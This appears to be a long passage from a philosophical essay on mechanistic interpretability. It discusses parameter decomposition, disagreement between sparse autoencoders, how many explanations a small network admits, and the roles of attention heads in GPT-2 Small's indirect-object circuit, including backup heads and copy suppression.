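Parameter decomposition is a way of finding units in the weights themselves. The idea is that a network needs only part of its weights for any given input, and that weights repeatedly needed together may belong to the same mechanism. The method splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, as 5 can be split into 3 and 2, or into 7 and −2.

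*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component has a value for every weight in the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains the components so that those few reproduce the network's output. Older methods of factorising weight matrices also produce parts that add up to the original, but they don't require that the parts be simple or that only a few be needed at a time.

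Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identify several weaknesses of this method. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, the results are sensitive to how many components the researcher keeps, and gradients often estimate causal importance poorly. Their method divides each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent, written U_c V_cᵀ, responds to one input direction, V_c, and adds to one output direction, U_c.

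A small trained network then predicts the causal importance g_c of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. It defines importance by ablation. If g_c is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g_c is 1, the subcomponent must stay intact. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. The training loss penalises three things: differences between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, changes in the output caused by the random ablations, and high values of g_c. The last penalty is necessary because the method could otherwise mark every subcomponent as important.

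In the made-up matrix of weights from "Michael Jordan" and "Serena Williams" to "basketball", "tennis" and "American", the rows were (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2). Suppose each input mentions only one of the two athletes. If each row is a subcomponent, a text about Jordan needs only the first. If each column is a subcomponent, the same text needs two, one for "basketball" and one for "American". The penalty on importance therefore favours the rows. This offers an answer to Beckmann's worry that one can read any weight matrix either way.

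However, the answer depends on the data. If the two athletes were always mentioned together, each with an activation of 1, a single subcomponent whose two rows are both (1.5, 1.5, 2) would produce the correct output, (3, 3, 4). The remainder, with the rows (1.5, −1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 1.5, 0), would contribute nothing on those inputs. The network's weights, and so its dispositions, are the same in both cases, but the method would divide them differently.

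Requiring that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination also exposes contributions that mask each other. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all unimportant parts at once could discard them. Removing only one changes the output, so both count as important under the stricter test, which allows any combination.

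### From toy networks to a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, uses random ablations but also searches for the combination of supposedly harmless ablations that damages the output most, and trains the subcomponents to withstand it. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text.

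The subcomponents imitated the model imperfectly. With random ablations, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27% of its training. With only the important subcomponents kept, it did as well as it had after 8% to 12%, depending on the threshold for importance. The decomposition also withstood only limited searches for harmful ablations. The divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is 0 if they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. The claim "removable in any combination" covers an enormous number of untested conditions, and the longer search found some in which it was false. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they don't claim that the present level is sufficient.

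The subcomponents compared more favourably with transcoders. At a given level of sparsity, they damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders trained in the usual way, though this clear advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objectives. The subcomponents also showed no sign of feature splitting. As the number available increased from half the original to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

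Bushnaq and colleagues found that they needed two definitions of when a subcomponent is "active". One is its causal importance. The other is its local activation, which measures how strongly the incoming vector h lines up with its input direction:

a_c = ‖U_c‖ V_cᵀ h

A subcomponent can be active in the local sense but have low importance if it responds strongly and later components cancel its effect. A statement that a component "was active" can therefore mean either that its stimulus occurred or that the output depended on it.

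Researchers have made a similar distinction for attention layers, where subcomponents of the query and key matrices work in pairs. Static interaction strength measures how strongly a pair would affect attention between two positions a given distance apart. Data-dependent interaction strength measures how much the pair contributed on a particular prompt. The first comes close to measuring a disposition, and the second an activity. The static measure doesn't depend on weights alone, because the subcomponents' average activations on text determine its sign.

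One pair had a strong static interaction at short distances in several heads. Ablating its query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query subcomponents made very little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that several heads jointly attend to the previous token. If so, calling a single head the "previous token head" attributes to one built-in part an operation spread over several.

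### Defining features by mechanisms

Parameter decomposition also suggests a new definition of a feature. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed that researchers first find a network's mechanisms, which are its parameter components, and then define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Mentions Michael Jordan" is a feature of the small network above because a component responds to it, not because people find the concept natural. This definition reverses the usual order, in which researchers find features first and then ask how the network computes with them. It also defines features in terms of dispositions, since a feature is now the stimulus condition of some component.

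One objection is that the definition would work just as well with activations in place of parameters. A researcher using the older autoencoder approach could call circuits of latents "mechanisms" and define features as whatever activates those circuits. The definition therefore does not make parameter decomposition a new paradigm.

This objection succeeds against the definition taken alone. But parameter decomposition also requires that its mechanisms add up to the network's weights and that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. These requirements distinguish it from autoencoders, whose latents don't have to meet either. The requirement about weights is weaker than it sounds, though, because any set of parts adds up to the original if one includes a remainder. The 2026 method includes one, which training is meant to keep small. With the remainder removed and every subcomponent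 intact, the model predicted text as well as it had after 82% of its training. The remainder may therefore contain something that the explanation needs, a concern much like the one about autoencoders' reconstruction errors.

### Detectors and name movers

The units differ both in how researchers find them and in what makes something count as one:

| Unit | How researchers find it | What picks it out |
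|---|---|---|
| Neuron | It is part of the architecture | Its place in the network |
| Feature, as Barez and colleagues define it | Probes or sparse decomposition, then intervention | A concept that activates it and the effect on related behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | Reconstructing activations with few active units | A recurring pattern in the activations |
| Transcoder latent | Imitating a layer with few active units | A trigger and a contribution to the layer's output |
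| Circuit | Attribution or ablation on a task | Its effect on the task |
| Variable in a causal abstraction | Interchange interventions | Its operation in an algorithm |
| Parameter component | Dividing up the weights | Its operation and the inputs that need it |

The names researchers give to components often hide these differences. "Detector", as in the curve detectors of image models, names a component by its trigger and attributes a disposition to it. A smoke detector is still a smoke detector even if there is never a fire. "Name mover", the label for certain heads in a circuit that completes sentences with a person's name, refers to the activity of moving a name from one position to another. But researchers also call these heads name movers when the prompt contains no names, and the label must then mean that the head would move a name if there were one.

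Some components can be described in both vocabularies. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one pair of attention subcomponents as a detector for "it" followed by a verb such as "is". "Detector" is a reasonable name because one member of the pair responds to "it" and the other to such verbs. When both words are present, the pair changes the amount of attention from the verb to "it", and a name based on that activity would be quite different.

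Arora and colleagues mix the two kinds of name within a single circuit. The groups called "Dallas" and "Texas" are named after a subject, while "say a capital" and "say Austin" are named after an effect on the output. The neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group has an automatically generated description based on its trigger, the word "is" in references to state capitals. Arora and colleagues tested the neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by amounts between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about capitals. In most cases, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This result supports the name "say a capital", whereas the description covers only when the neuron becomes active.

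## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Neurons, autoencoder latents and parameter components are different ways of dividing the same network. A realist about components thinks that one division is right, and that a trained network has parts before researchers find them, just as cells had ribosomes before anyone saw one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim precise by defining a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (including every necessary feature) and atomic (containing no unit that divides into smaller ones).

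A weaker realism, which is hard to deny, holds only that some descriptions of a network's parts are false. For example, the two neurons that compute the difference between two numbers do not encode the larger number, so it is false to say that they pass it on for a later subtraction. The dispute is mostly about whether a network has only one correct decomposition.

### The argument from success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. They start from generalisation, a network's success on inputs outside its training data. Structured data can be compressed, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. A network that generalises has captured some of the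 structure in its data, and they argue that the network develops internal structure in the process. They call the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, known as the no-miracles argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They first argue that a network's accurate predictions about new data would be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

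This gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is more than a convenient story, but less reason to think that only one explanation could succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that ur-explanations are unique, but the no-miracles argument does not establish this, and they offer no other argument for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

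Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a good match does not guarantee a single correct decomposition either. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations on some distribution of inputs. A record of every multiplication matches perfectly, though they agree that it is rarely a good explanation. The rule max(0, x1) also matches the example neuron perfectly on three inputs, but not on others. On a narrow distribution, the standard therefore tests claims about a component's activities but not about its dispositions.

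### The carving problem

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall complains that mechanist philosophy gives no method for dividing a system into parts. One can reconstruct her complaint for networks using Craver's test of relevance, which determines whether a given part matters but not which parts to test. In the network that computes differences, the neurons have activations p = max(0, x1 − x2) and q = max(0, x2 − x1), and the output is p + q. A researcher could instead divide the same layer into s = p + q and d = p − q. Changing the input can change s, and changing s while holding d fixed changes the output, so s passes the test. But p also passes when x1 is larger. Both divisions are therefore compatible with the test, one with a single part that holds the absolute difference and the other with two parts that each handle one case. ReLU acts on p and q separately, which is a reason to prefer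 them, but the test does not take this into account.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop assuming that there is "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, cells and molecules, and no single level is the mechanistic one. The paper recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. It would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Autoencoders of different sizes find different features, and on this view that is not a failure.

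The biological examples support only part of this conclusion. A neuron contains ion channels, so descriptions of the neuron and of its channels can both be true. A realist can accept both and still claim that each level has one correct division. Rival divisions at the same level, offered for the same purpose, are a more serious challenge to that claim.

### Autoencoders that disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on one MLP layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

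To compare them, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent with a counterpart in the other autoencoder to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the directions that activate the latents and once on the directions that the latents contribute. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of latents were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents.

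Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned counterpart responded to characters embedded in longer words.

The overlap between autoencoders depended on the method. The figures above come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activation shared more latents, and earlier studies of smaller ones had found over 90% shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it.

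These results count against treating the latents from one training run as a list of the network's features, but they don't show that the network has no such features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle. A realist can reply that training runs may disagree even though the network has definite features, just as two thermometers may disagree about a room's temperature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the subspaces that latents occupy recur across seeds even when individual latents do not. Different pairs of directions can lie in the same plane, so the stable unit may be the subspace rather than the individual latent.

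Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes, including eight trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They used a method called stitching, which adds a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder missed. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates information that the smaller autoencoder already represented. The larger autoencoders had latents of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

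A larger autoencoder is not necessarily closer to a canonical set of latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. With nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The pressure for sparsity favours the nine combinations, even if colour and shape vary independently.

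Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training further autoencoders on the output directions of existing latents. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The pieces resembled latents from smaller autoencoders, which suggests that simply training larger autoencoders will not produce atomic units.

Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their result also concerns directions, and a direction that has parts may still work as a single trigger. For example, a later neuron might become active only when "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" are all present, and then add "relativity" to the stream. That would be a reason to treat Einstein as one feature when explaining the neuron.

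### Many explanations of one small network

Autoencoders only approximate a network's activations, so some of their disagreement could come from error. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and looked for different explanations of its behaviour that met the same criteria.

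Their first search started with circuits. Of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, the researchers looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. But an overview figure in the paper gives 25 unique abstractions, so the larger number may include many variants of the same few algorithms.

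A made-up neuron with activation A + B shows how one component can have two labels. To treat it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1:

| Inputs A, B | Activation | Value with a cut-off of 0.5 | Value with a cut-off of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cut-off and AND with the higher one. The rest of the circuit does not necessarily rule out either label.

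The second search started with two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A and not B" or "B and not A". Interchange interventions gave perfect results for both algorithms, with 159 different mappings from their variables to the network's neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

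An explanation can therefore pass these tests perfectly and still have many rivals, but not all the rivals contradict one another. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with two copies of a neuron contains both. A full explanation would include both copies, which is why other researchers measure a circuit's completeness as well as its faithfulness. Similarly, the labels OR and AND both simplify one exact rule, A + B. A realist could say that this rule is the correct description and that the ambiguity arises only when researchers simplify it.

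Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states. They also considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not identify a single explanation.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

An interchange intervention needs a map that specifies which activations correspond to which values of an algorithm's variables. Most researchers assume that a linear map is enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter and colleagues, concludes that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the map is unrestricted. Under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm that produces the right outputs.

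A lookup table helps explain why. Suppose each of the four XOR inputs produces a different activation vector in some layer. An unrestricted map can list the four vectors and assign each one the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. If an intervention creates a combination of values that no input produces, the map can assign that combination an activation vector from which the remaining layers give the required answer, if one exists. The fit then comes from the map and is little evidence of how the network works.

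The problem also appeared in experiments. With non-linear maps, the predicted and actual results of interventions matched more than 80% of the time in untrained models with random weights. A good fit with a very flexible map is therefore weak evidence that a network carries out an algorithm.

Some algorithms are still excluded. For example, no map can recover the larger number from the activations of the two neurons in the network that computes differences. The dilemma in the paper's title is that restricting the map to linear functions would exclude more algorithms, but requires assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly. If that assumption is wrong, researchers could miss the algorithm the network actually uses.

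### Shorter explanations, equivalent explanations and rules of inference

If several explanations pass the same tests, researchers could prefer the shortest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop this idea using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how processes combine. Their framework separates a model's parts and wiring from the functions those parts carry out. An explanation has to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does, within a chosen tolerance. Among explanations that meet this condition, the best has the lowest total cost:

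total cost = cost of describing the parts and wiring + cost of interpreting the parts

Suppose a decomposition takes 100 bits to describe and 40 to interpret, and that dividing its parts into smaller ones reduces the description to 70 bits. If interpretation now takes 60 bits, the total falls from 140 to 130 and the new decomposition is better. If interpretation takes 80, the total rises to 150 and the original is better.

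This rule gives a reason to reject a record of every multiplication, but it does not guarantee one best decomposition, because two could rank equally. Researchers also choose the tolerance and the inputs on which to measure errors, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that the effort of interpretation depends on who is interpreting. The shortest explanation may therefore differ from person to person.

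Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a model can have several interpretations, and call two of them equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They test for equivalence without writing down either interpretation. They create variants of two models by changing components outside the circuit for a task, then check whether variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of different models, allowing for linear transformations. The models' "congruity" is 1 if this is true about half the time, which means the models are indistinguishable, and 0 if it is always true.

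Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two detected duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. When pretrained models had to complete a sentence with the right name, average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

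This approach could reduce the number of competing interpretations by counting equivalent ones as the same. However, researchers have to choose a circuit before they can change the components outside it, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small network. The test also relies on linear similarity, so part of the problem with alignment maps applies to it too.

Hu and colleagues propose rules for drawing conclusions instead of a new measure. They want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from other levels. Researchers should then establish whether the network uses the information in a unit, what operation the unit performs and how the units depend on one another. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across seeds or models, and reconsider their choice of unit if something else is more stable.

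An example from neuroscience shows why the separate steps matter. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden intervention also disturbs other regions, so its effect does not reveal what the silenced region normally does. Similarly, a large effect from ablating a latent doesn't show that the latent is one of the network's real parts. Recurrence across seeds and methods is stronger evidence that a unit is real, though Hu and colleagues allow that several levels may each capture a different part of a mechanism.

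### Agreement about the whole, disagreement about the parts

None of these works addresses whether two decompositions could agree on every disposition of a whole network and still differ on the dispositions of its parts. This section's answer is a reconstruction, and it depends on what counts as a disposition of the whole network.

If only responses to inputs count, a network clearly has one correct decomposition. For example, the activations show which of the two analyses of the network that computes differences is right.

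The harder case is one in which both decompositions describe the weights exactly. Take the small layer that links "Michael Jordan" and "Serena Williams" to "basketball", "tennis" and "American". One decomposition has a part for each athlete. Another has a part for what the two athletes have in common and a part for how they differ. The table gives each part's contribution to the three outputs, in that order:

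| Part | Text mentions only Jordan | Text mentions only Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Williams | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 2) |
| Common | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 2) |
| Difference | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5, 0) |

For any input, the first two parts add up to the same output as the last two, but the parts have different dispositions. Removing the Williams part would leave the response to Jordan unchanged, while removing the difference part would make the layer add equally to "basketball" and "tennis". Both statements are true of the same weights. Researchers can also translate any intervention from one scheme into the other, so no experiment on the layer could confirm one decomposition and refute the other. For instance, removing the Williams part is the same as removing the "Serena Williams" row from both the common part and the difference part.

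So even a complete list of what the network would do, under every input and every internal intervention, does not determine which parts it has. A realist needs some further fact. One candidate is how few parts the network needs for the inputs it actually receives, which is the criterion behind parameter decomposition. By this criterion, the first decomposition is better if each text mentions only one athlete, and the second is better if every text mentions both equally.

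On this view, a network might have one correct decomposition relative to a given distribution of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept this, because they already define an ur-explanation relative to such a distribution. The drawback is that the correct decomposition could change when users start typing different things, even though the weights stay the same.

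## Whether components keep their roles across contexts

Researchers usually infer a component's role from one set of prompts. If that role is a stable disposition, the component's effect should appear wherever its stimulus condition holds, including on prompts and in experiments that researchers didn't use to infer the role. The best-known test case is a group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

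### A circuit for choosing a name

In the indirect object identification task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56.

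Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names that have appeared so far, rules out any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attributed most of this computation to 26 of the model's 144 heads. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
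| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which also signals a repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
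| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sends directly to a chosen destination with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They identified the name movers by using the logits as the destination, then the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries, and continued this way back to the first layer.

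They then tested the roles separately. To check that name movers copy, they took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP and calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to that vector. For all three name movers, the name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

For the S-inhibition heads, they swapped in outputs from sentences that changed which name was repeated, where it first occurred, or both. When both were reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple formula fits the results:

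logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. T is defined the same way for the repeated name, except that it is 0 if the name is random. Position matters more than the name. Outputs from sentences with longer openings worked equally well, as long as the two occurrences of the subject's name stayed the same distance apart.

When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to test whether the two responded alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or formed a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The circuit therefore does roughly what the model does on these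 sentences without sharing all of its dispositions. It also leaves out the MLPs' contribution, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

### The same heads on other text

Some heads keep their roles well outside the task. On sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. Head 0.10, which is labeled a "duplicate token head" like 0.1 and 3.0, did not stand out. On web text it mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the name's earlier occurrence. Its stimulus condition seems to be a repeated name, so the label is too broad.

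The induction heads respond to the same pattern across contexts, but their effect varies. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it next. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". An induction head's effect on the answer therefore depends on which later heads respond to its output.

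Other labels may be too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit that contains the "name mover" heads in a larger model, with minor differences, and argues that part of the circuit is a general procedure for copying from a list of options. If so, "name mover" describes only what the heads did on sentences where the options were names.

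A recent experiment suggests that a name mover's role is better described in terms of the activations it receives than the words in the prompt. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) inserted activations for a different name into the task. The circuit stayed intact but carried the inserted name to the output, and that name became the top answer in five or six of six test cells in two models. The sample is very small, but the result fits the conditional "if the head attends to a position, it copies the name encoded there" and not "the head copies a name that appears in the prompt".

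Altered prompts also test the algorithm as a whole. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part that the model has to complete. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time, so the mere presence of an extra sentence does not explain the errors.

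The drop supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition. But both names are repeated here, so ruling out every repeated name would leave no answer, and the model still preferred "Mary" in about three quarters of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) makes the test more precise with prompts in which "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should answer "John". The stated algorithm therefore describes prompts with one repeated name better than the heads' responses to repetition in general.

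### Backup heads and self-repair

Most roles had several heads, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, though with small effects on the output. Of the others, two attended equally to both names and copied both.

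Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and removed one layer's output at a time. They measured both the layer's direct effect, with everything else held at its original value, and its total effect, which includes the resulting changes in later layers. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the removed layer's direct effect. Typically, one later attention layer contributed more, and MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

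An example adapted from McGrath and colleagues shows why removing a component can mislead in both self-repair and erasure. The output is x + f, where f depends on x, and x is 3 on this input. In self-repair, f is 0 when x is 3 and becomes 3 if x changes to 0, so the output stays at 3. In erasure, f is always −x, so the output stays at 0. Removing x changes the output in neither case, although its direct effect is 3 in both.

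Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

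Part of this repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, which makes every remaining contribution count for more. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and r is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, though every other component's output is unchanged. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling on average, but treat that figure as a rough guide.

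Backup heads confound the removal test much as a fink does, because the test changes what the researcher is trying to measure. The 5% drop could mislead someone into thinking that the name movers contribute almost nothing. But a fink removes or creates a disposition, and it isn't clear that any head gains or loses one here. The name movers would still copy any name they attended to if someone restored them. Rushing and Nanda report that some of the backup heads also move names on general text. They began doing so on the task's sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive.

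Rushing and Nanda suggest that name movers and their backups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers usually remove this signal. On that reading, a backup head is like a sprinkler set to a higher temperature than another in the same room. It normally stays off because the first sprinkler puts the fire out. If the first is disabled, the room gets hot enough to trigger the second, whose disposition hasn't changed. The evidence for this reading is preliminary. Rushing and Nanda also observe that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

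If the sprinkler comparison is right, the backup heads have a stable disposition, but its stimulus condition includes the state of other heads. They "move names" on this task in the damaged model but not in the intact one. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original layer is responsible for an output, or the layers that would have compensated for it. The original layer explains how the model produced the answer. Removing it would have made little difference because of what the compensating layers would then have done.

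### Copy suppression as a mask

The negative name movers were harder to understand because they lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on web text. If earlier components predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

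McDougall and colleagues looked for this stimulus and effect in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream predicted a single token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the strongest match was the same token earlier in the text.

To check the description against real text, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They compared this with removing the head's whole direct contribution:

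share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept / shift with everything removed)

If the two shifts were 0.231 and 1, the share would be 76.9%, the figure McDougall and colleagues found. The label "negative name mover" therefore described one manifestation of a wider disposition. On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, and head 10.7 suppresses it. The wider description is still incomplete, because McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

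The negative heads act as a mask on the name movers. The name movers still raise the logit of "Mary", but part of the effect does not reach the output. After Wang and colleagues removed head 11.10 from their circuit, also removing head 10.7 increased the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

The match is imperfect because ordinary packing material surrounds a glass whether or not anything strikes it, whereas this mask is present only while the name movers predict "Mary". Otherwise, the negative heads have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the task. Some of the rest comes from the backup heads, which work by a different mechanism.

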